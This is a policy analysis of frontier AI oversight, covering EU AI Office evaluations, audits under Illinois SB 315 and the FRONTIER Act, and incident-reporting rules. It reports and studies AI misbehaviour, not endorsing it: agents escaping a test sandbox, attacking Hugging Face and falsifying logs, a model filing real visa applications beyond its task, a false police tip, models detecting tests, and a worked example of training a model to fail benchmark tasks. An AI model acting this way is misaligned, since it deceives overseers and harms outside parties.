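Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model either to check compliance, when the documents it has obtained from the provider are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk. The Office must first consult the member states' AI Board. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access.

The Commission can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights or versions with fewer safeguards. The Commission could argue that both are appropriate means, and it would have a good case if it were testing for dangerous capabilities. A provider might reply that an interface is enough and that copying the weights to a government computer creates a new risk of theft. The request must state its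 legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the provider's own tests and safeguards.

A scientific panel of experts can prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". Panel members must have current expertise and be independent of AI providers. They can send an alert if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if a model seems to belong in the systemic-risk tier but isn't there. The second kind of alert could help the Commission find capable models trained below the compute threshold. The AI Office decides whether to act on an alert. The Commission can also appoint panel members or other independent experts to carry out the evaluation for it.

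It may need them. The evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If half of them ran tests in teams of three, and each test took 20 working days, the six teams could finish about 65 tests a year. Checking 15 models for each of the four risks named in the Code of Practice would take 60 tests, leaving almost no time for updated models or tests that went wrong. The unit could examine a few models properly each year, but it couldn't routinely check what every developer reports.

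### The dispute over secret tests

A realistic hacking benchmark can contain working attacks on software that people still use, so publishing it would help criminals. A foreign intelligence service might learn from the threshold alone which attacks the NSA considers difficult.

Secrecy also stops developers from training to the test. The usual worry with benchmarks is that a model will score too high because it has memorised the answers. Under the executive order, a developer might prefer a low score, because a high one leads to designation and perhaps a month's delay. Suppose a model can solve half of a benchmark's 200 tasks, and the threshold for designation is 45%. If the developer learned what 40 of the tasks were and trained the model to fail them, the model would solve about 80 of the other 160, score about 40% and escape designation. Some models can also recognise tests without the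 developer's help, and secrecy doesn't fully prevent that.

The case against secrecy is that outsiders can't check the standard or the judgment. If a model scores 42% on those 200 tasks, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so its true ability could be on either side of the 45% threshold. Outsiders told only that the model was not designated wouldn't know that the result was so close, or whether the testers had tried hard enough.

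The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects in particular that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, with the agencies still making the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't rely on AI developers for money. But because they depend on the government, they would be better at finding technical errors than at resisting political pressure. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because early access to a powerful model is valuable and companies currently can't tell how to qualify for it.

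The Associated Press compares AI testing with American crash tests, for which officials set national standards and publish the results. The comparison is only partly fair, because preparing for a published crash test usually makes a car stronger, whereas a developer that prepares for a published hacking test may gain only a misleading score.

Officials can still publish a great deal about a test without revealing its questions. CAISI published V4's scores on PortBench, what the benchmark measures and how much text it let the model process, but kept the tasks private. The NSA could also disclose how many tasks it used, the margin of error and whether it tested a version without safeguards. It has a stronger reason to withhold the threshold, since a developer that knew the threshold could aim just below it. Neither argument for secrecy justifies withholding the framework, which is unclassified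 and which three developers have already seen in draft.

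## Audits and evaluations by independent bodies

Government testers can examine only a few models each year, so lawmakers increasingly want private third parties to check developers too. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, and a bill in Congress would license some auditors. The term "auditing" covers three different kinds of work.

### Three jobs with one name

Suppose a developer promises in its frontier AI framework to withhold any model that helps 30% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure. In an audit of procedures, an auditor could check whether the developer ran that test, recorded the result honestly and followed its own rule.

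An auditor could also check whether the company complied with the law, for example whether its framework covers every topic the statute lists. The hardest job is to judge whether the model is safe enough, including whether 30% was a sensible limit.

A company can pass checks on whether it obeys the law and follows its own framework, and still release a dangerous model. The two checks overlap under US state laws on frontier AI, because a company that breaks its own framework also breaks the law.

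| Rule | Status | What the outsider checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | What the model can do; the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding; audits from 2028 | Whether the developer follows its framework and the law on frameworks |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Proposed | Whether the developer follows its framework |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Proposed | Whether the developer's precautions are good enough |
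| White House accord | Voluntary | Whether the company's internal controls work |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Binding; enforced since July 2023 | How a hiring tool's results differ by sex and race, with no pass mark |
| China's personal information audits | Binding since May 2025 | Whether the company complies with privacy law |

California and New York State don't require an audit of frontier developers. China's compulsory audits concern privacy, so they would not show whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Under CAC measures from 2025, a company that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people, a number a popular chatbot could easily reach, must audit its compliance at least every two years. The company can do the audit itself, but officials can order it to hire a professional firm after a large leak or if they find serious risks.

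### Outside evaluators under the EU's Code

Under the Code of Practice, outsiders test the model rather than audit the company. For each systemic risk, a developer that has signed the code must have both its own staff and independent evaluators test the model. The evaluators need expertise in that risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. The developer must give them enough access, information and time. It may not store or analyse their questions and the model's answers without their permission, because it could otherwise train its next model on the questions.

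There are two exceptions. The first is for a model at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed. The second is for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. That developer can rely on its own tests, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Developers may need the second exception fairly often, since few organisations know both how to test a language model and how to handle pathogens. A company could also abuse the exception by offering so little money that nobody applies. The AI Office might notice, because the company must explain in its model report why it used no outside evaluator. If it used one, it must include any available reports and explain its choice of evaluator.

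Signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to their models after release, so that the evaluators can look for risks the earlier tests missed. This is useful because the first round of testing may last only a month.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits only of large frontier developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that a developer must hire an auditor from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, and then have an audit every year. The first reports may therefore not appear until well into 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit first, so they can fix problems before they have to publish them.

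Lawyers describe the audit's scope differently. Levi and colleagues say it covers the developer's obligations under the whole act, but DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says it covers only the section on frontier AI frameworks. The narrower reading seems safer to rely on because DLA Piper quotes the statute's wording. On that reading, the auditor would check whether the company wrote, published and followed a list of commitments that appears adequate, but not whether it reported safety incidents on time. On either reading, the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the company's risk thresholds are strict enough.

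The auditor is entitled to all the materials it needs but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. Its report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any deviations and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have enough power to enforce it. An auditor might find, for example, that a safety chief could object to a release but could not delay it.

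Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. As DLA Piper points out, the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted version, so the developer decides, at least initially, how much its regulator can read. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model plus five years, so the evidence would probably still exist if the state sued.

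Virginia's SB 384 directs officials to study the feasibility and potential effects of a system of independent verification organisations, which would be private auditors licensed by the government.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the Great American AI Act discussion draft, is the federal bill that would create such a system. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original version, introduced as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

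The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers of models above 10^26 operations into three tiers. It counts the revenue and AI development spending of a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
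| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual audit and continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

A company must meet both tests to enter a higher tier, so a well-funded laboratory without customers would need no auditor.

The annual compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and forbid notes or copies. The bill is unclear about whether officials would see the unredacted audit report. Under the audit clause they receive a redacted report, but a separate clause requires the developer to send the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication.

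The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Suppose a model brings $20 billion of benefits a year, and an assessor estimates a one in 1,000 chance each year that it will cause a $5 trillion disaster. The expected annual loss is $5 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is one in 200, the expected loss is $25 billion and the model fails. No test available today can reliably distinguish those two probabilities, so the verdict could depend on which assessor the company hired.

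The test also permits more danger as a model becomes more useful, even if the people at risk don't benefit. Its advantage is that it requires someone outside the company to answer the question that the state laws don't address. A fixed limit on risk would be easier to apply, but it could block a model that was likely to save far more lives than it endangered.

Congress would leave most of the details to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Each applicant would submit a plan setting out its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications and explaining how it would keep up with new technology. The applicant would also have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary could issue a licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate.

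An organisation would lose its licence if it lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the test. In the last case, it could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give the organisation a good reason to put its warnings in writing.

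The organisation would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to respond to any recommendations, and the organisation would then have seven days to say whether the response was adequate. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the organisation would have to issue a further report within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary, who could consider an emergency order against the model.

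Officials could see the full report and order extra assessments. The work would cover models that the company used only internally, a considerable advantage over waiting for a public release.

The bill protects a licensed organisation from lawsuits over a disaster involving a model it assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms would enter the market if one missed fault could bankrupt them. But the protection also removes a reason to be careful, leaving the threat of losing the licence as the main one.

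The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among the bill's targets. The bill could therefore have blocked Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan released a revision in November 2026 that doesn't override stronger state laws. The revision still relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, but he hasn't formally backed it.

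Two rival proposals would give the government more control. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use independent verification organisations, but it would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. None of the three proposals is law.

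### The White House accord

A voluntary scheme will start sooner. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk, for SpaceX's xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company will have an "independent external auditor" assess whether its internal controls work. A board committee at each company will then review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

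The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to set minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company sets the standards it should be measured against. Each company will write its own standards, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit.

The accord could still produce useful evidence more than a year before Illinois does. If an auditor found that a company couldn't reliably shut down its own agents, the board would learn something important, whether or not the company had broken a law. The accord also says that turning these steps into legislation may eventually make sense.

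### Bias audits in New York City

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool.

The auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected most often. In the earlier example of the Lyon company, the tool shortlisted 93% of qualified men and 87% of qualified women. On those figures, the impact ratio for women is:

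0.87 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 0.94

American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the audit requirement, although it might face a claim under older discrimination law.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices from 13.

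Employers that published no audit weren't necessarily breaking the law. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools fit that description. An employer without a published audit might use no such tool, consider its tool exempt, or be ignoring the law, and outsiders can't tell which from its website. The researchers called this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which could mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse results decided the law didn't cover them.

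The New York State Comptroller published the official review in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, operators misdirected about three-quarters of them.

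A complaint-based system was unlikely to work here because rejected applicants usually can't tell that a tool was biased or that an employer should have published an audit.

Illinois avoids some of these problems. Coverage under its law depends on training compute and revenue, so a company has less room to argue that it isn't covered. The law will probably cover only a handful of developers, and the Attorney General can easily notice if one sends no report. Judging a report's quality will be much harder, and the city's experience suggests that an agency without technical staff will miss most problems.

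### Who pays, and who chooses

Under the Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act and Local Law 144, the company that needs the audit chooses and pays the auditor, which gives an auditor that wants next year's contract a reason to be lenient.

Financial auditing has long had the same problem. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audit work and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding enormous debts. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. It also required audit firms to change the lead partner on each audit every five years and created a board to inspect the firms.

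There is good experimental evidence that changing who pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

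The experiment tested these changes together, so it can't show which one mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to recheck than AI risk, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney. Still, the main remedy would be easy to apply to AI. Developers could pay a fee to a public body, which would choose the auditor.

Random assignment needs a large pool of qualified auditors, which frontier AI doesn't have. If three verification organisations shared five clients, an organisation could lose half its income by losing one client, which would make it harder to challenge any of its clients. Rotation limits overly close relationships between auditors and companies, but it also removes the auditors who know a company's systems best. The Chinese privacy measures, for example, bar a firm from auditing the same company more than three times in a row.

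Specialists would be harder to find than the money for audits, because the developers being audited also want to hire them. An audit that took ten specialists a full year at $500,000 each would cost $5 million, or 1% of the revenue of a company that only just qualifies under the Illinois law. The burden would be heaviest for a company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's large tier. Three such audits over 36 months would cost it $15 million, which is 30% of its $50 million in revenue over the same period but only 1.5% of its $1 billion in AI spending.

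### Access and its limits

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, published in August 2025, shows how much an independent evaluation depends on the evaluator's access. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and 17 minutes. METR could have produced much of that estimate with only the access an ordinary customer has.

OpenAI also gave METR access to GPT-5's reasoning text, which ordinary customers couldn't see in full. METR found passages that identified the situation as a test, some of which named METR as the likely tester. The final answers alone would not have revealed this. Test detection matters because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would with a customer.

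OpenAI also answered METR's questions about how it had trained GPT-5, including whether the training might have made the model's reasoning text misleading. These answers supported METR's conclusion that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through the routes METR examined, such as sabotage or escape. But METR had to trust the answers because it couldn't inspect the training records.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. To its credit, METR disclosed this condition, but readers still can't tell what, if anything, OpenAI removed.

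Auditors under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act would be in a stronger position because they could demand internal records instead of relying on a questionnaire. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in a year later suggests how much such records can add, since an outsider could hardly have discovered the agents' unsanctioned message board by asking the model questions.

Auditors who can read unreleased research or copy a model's weights become targets for spies and could take secrets to a competitor. On-site review reduces that risk, but auditors who can't take notes will struggle to check a large set of test results or defend their findings later. The FRONTIER Act handles this reasonably well for verification organisations. It requires security restrictions to be narrow and the report to describe any material limit on access, so readers would know what the assessor couldn't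 check.

### Auditors without agreed standards

Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but none specific to frontier AI exist yet. Financial auditors have rules on how many transactions to sample, how large an error must be to matter, and what to report when evidence is missing. AI auditors have no comparable rules for deciding whether 100 novices are enough for a biology trial or how many failed safeguards amount to a material problem.

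For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with Local Law 144. They found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and auditors had trouble getting data. Auditors, vendors and employers worked out for themselves what the law meant in practice.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI audits, has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to make audits comparable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines the lowest level as a limited audit over a fixed period and the highest as continuous verification designed to detect deception by the company. Readers could then easily see that a two-week review based on company documents offers much less assurance than a year of direct access. Higher levels would cost more and require companies to share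 more secrets.

Nat Purser, AVERI's US policy director, welcomed the July FRONTIER Act's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases, but asked for further improvements. The bill would let verification organisations subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for the result. For example, a firm that understands company governance could hire biologists to assess a pathogen trial. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether there were enough verification organisations and whether they were still independent.

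Licensing would keep out unqualified firms, but it could also protect the first few licensed firms from competition. The Under Secretary would need staff who can judge applicants' methods, and they would come from the same small pool as the auditors. Lawmakers could ease the shortage by starting with checks that ordinary auditors already know how to do, such as confirming that a company ran the tests it promised and kept the results. Judging whether a model is safe enough will take longer, because auditors first need better evidence of how test scores relate to real harm.

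## Reporting incidents after a model is in use

An auditor or a government tester examines a model for a few weeks. Customers then use it for months or years, often in ways that no tester tried. If evaluators run a model 2,000 times and never see a particular fault, a common rule of thumb says the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a chatbot that handles 10 million conversations a day would produce 15,000 faults a day.

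Some failures start with an accident that nobody would think to test for. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the incident.

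*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses of incident reports, including preventing repeat incidents, finding new risks, checking whether safeguards work and helping insurers price risk. It counts both harmful events and near misses as incidents, but notes that experts had not agreed on a definition by July 2025. Most lawmakers have chosen narrower definitions than the paper's.

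### Definitions and deadlines

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets the deadline at two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

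| Rule | What is reportable | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (binding) | Serious incidents | Provider, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious incidents, graded by type | Signatory, to the same authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
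| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Serious incidents | Provider, to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach |
| California SB 53 (binding) | Injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if death or serious injury is imminent |
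| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (binding from 2027) | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Frontier developer, to the state | 72 hours |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures (binding since November 2025) | Incidents graded "relatively major" or worse, such as a leak of a million people's data | Network operator, to the provincial CAC office; critical infrastructure operators, to their regulator and the police | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
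| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Critical safety incidents, even without actual harm | Frontier developer, to CAISI | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| US federal guidance of October 2026 (voluntary) | "Control incidents" and near misses | Developer, to NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA | No legal deadline |

The EU definition covers slow harms as well as sudden ones. If the Lyon company from an earlier section found, a year after launch, that its hiring tool was rejecting women in breach of EU equality law, it would have to report the breach within 15 days of linking it to the tool. No American frontier law would cover such a case.

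China has the shortest deadlines, but its incident rules concern damage to networks and data, whatever caused it. A company that runs a public chatbot counts as a network operator, so it would have four hours to report the theft of two million users' chat records. The 2023 measures on generative AI also require providers to report illegal content. A provider that finds its chatbot producing arguments for Taiwan's independence, for example, must stop the output, correct the model and tell the authorities. Neither set of rules has a category for a model that its developer loses control of but that doesn't damage anything.

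The reports also differ in content. California requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Under the Code, a report should give the chain of events, the model's part in it, the harm, the corrective action and the root cause. An official could use the Californian report to decide whether to contact the company, but not to warn other developers about the fault.

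### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable

When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California's was the only one of the three state frontier laws in force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Weights.** Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury. The break-in injured nobody.
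- **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually comes about. Nobody has reported harm on that scale.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but again there was no injury.
- **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" doesn't count.

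Only the last of these could apply. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at the company's monitoring. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes only tests meant to bring out deception, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

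The answer therefore depends on whether the deception showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The definition doesn't mention motive, which weakens the argument OpenAI could make that the agents were interested in a test, not in causing a disaster. Hundreds of agents that break into another company while falsifying their logs have also done much of what a catastrophic cyberattack would require.

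State officials decided that the incident was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". The office defended the same position after METR published its findings in late August. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considers it "far from clear" whether the breach was reportable under the California, New York or Illinois definitions. The deception clause gives OpenAI's critics a better case than Snow suggested.

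The New York and Illinois laws could not have required a report because they don't take effect until January 2027. A similar incident after that date would raise much the same question. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts all three state laws with the federal discussion draft, which doesn't require actual harm. The draft would probably have covered the agents' escape as a loss of control, although it doesn't list deception as a separate ground for reporting.

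Under the EU's AI Act, the break-in could count as a serious incident if the agents took personal data in breach of EU privacy law or did serious harm to property. When KQED reported on the attack in July, it was still unclear whether they had taken data about customers or partners. The break-in killed nobody, and it hardly fits "irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, because Hugging Face stopped it. The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches suggests that its drafters expected some attacks to count, but a breach must first meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. The research exemption discussed earlier might also apply.

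*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. This doesn't prove that the Act required OpenAI to do so, because a company under heavy scrutiny has good reasons to report an incident even when it is unsure whether it has to.

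By contrast, OpenAI filed no formal report on a later security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to a Commission spokesperson quoted in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv adds that the Act doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be before the reporting duty applies.

China's rules cover networks operated in mainland China, so they did not apply to this break-in. A Chinese platform attacked in the same way would have had to report the attack if its losses were large enough. The developer of the agents would have had no separate duty to report their escape.

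The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA fits the case best. As Hoefer explains, it defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is affected. It excludes cases where an outsider caused the behaviour, for instance by planting instructions for the agent to read. The Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications both seem to qualify. But the guidance is voluntary, and the agencies published it three months after the break-in. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has also told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and an official at the Department of War is designing the process.

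### The dispute over California's threshold

Critics of SB 53 object that it mostly requires reports only after an injury. The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required a report within 72 hours of an event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. New York's original bill took the same approach as SB 1047. Its sponsor's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press in 2025 that it could cover "events that haven’t yet led to harm". Legislators later made it more like SB 53.

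The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make AI companies report every hack or breach to the state. The governor's office added that lawmakers designed the law so they could update it as threats change. Wiener also defends it as a meaningful law that the governor was willing to sign.

The state's worry about volume is reasonable, because a small office that receives thousands of reports about minor faults could miss a serious one. But few companies train frontier models, and legislators could require immediate reports of serious escapes and a quarterly list of smaller ones. The statute's findings also weaken the defence, because they describe incident reports as a way to tell the government about "emerging risks", and a risk is no longer emerging once it has injured people.

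Several of the law's supporters now want it changed. Singer and colleagues, who favour the law's general approach, say that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to toughen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November a state report recommended expanding incident reporting, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), but the legislature would still have to act on it. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

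### Late discovery and candid reports

A reporting deadline helps little if the company doesn't notice the incident. In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, Hoefer reports. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so even if the state's law had covered the tip, Anthropic could have reported it on time in October. Similarly, Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test.

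A company that monitors its agents poorly will detect fewer incidents to report. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to monitor news coverage, research and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a way to report problems. GovAI proposes that governments also specify which records developers must keep, and require better ways to trace an agent back to its developer so that victims can find out whom to contact.

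It is harder to get companies to report candidly, because a good report shows what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to know. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but the Attorney General can still receive them. GovAI suggests piloting "safe harbors", which would give companies some legal protection for early and honest reports. Such protection would need limits so that a company could not escape responsibility for a disaster by reporting it first.

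### What the public will learn

California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports on critical safety incidents from January 2027, so the state has not yet published any totals. The reports will combine and anonymise the incidents, and Johnson (2025) points out that readers won't learn which models were involved. The EU's AI Act does not require anyone to publish a count of incidents for general-purpose models.

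California's first total of reported incidents could be zero, even though the governor's office refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The state interprets the law as excluding even the Hugging Face break-in. Most of what the public knows about these events comes from the companies, their victims and independent researchers.

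### Protection for employees, and channels for complaints

Employees may be the only people who know about an incident that their company would rather not report. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway.

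Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous disclosures and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Directors and senior officers see the disclosures each quarter, except any that accuse them personally.

The law's weak point is that it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. An engineer who trains models and notices falsified logs might not qualify, and an outside contractor hired to test the models would not. California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer if she reports what she reasonably believes to be a breach of the law, but a dangerous event that the company had no duty to report may not be a breach.

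The Future of Privacy Forum says Illinois has similar protections but mentions none in New York's law. The federal discussion draft would forbid retaliation against employees who report violations of federal AI laws but would not require an anonymous internal channel.

EU law protects a wider group of whistleblowers. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and it covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. The AI Office opened an online tool in November 2025 that lets people report suspected breaches anonymously in any official EU language. A contractor who tests models for a developer in Paris could use the tool without showing that safety was part of the job.

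People outside the company have fewer options. Anyone can complain to a national market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the AI Act, and a company that builds on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. Chinese providers must offer users a complaint channel and publish how long a reply will take, and users can also complain to the authorities. In California, the public can report a critical safety incident through the same Cal OES portal that developers use. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's reports is optional.

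## Investigations, penalties and removal from the market

A regulator that learns of an incident or a complaint can question the developer, order changes, take the model off the market or impose a fine. The European Commission has had its full powers over general-purpose models only since August 2026, and by early December the only one it had publicly used was the power to ask questions. Chinese officials usually act against the service by refusing to accept its filing or suspending it. In the US, most enforcement has come from state attorneys general, who have to persuade a court.

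### The European Commission's powers

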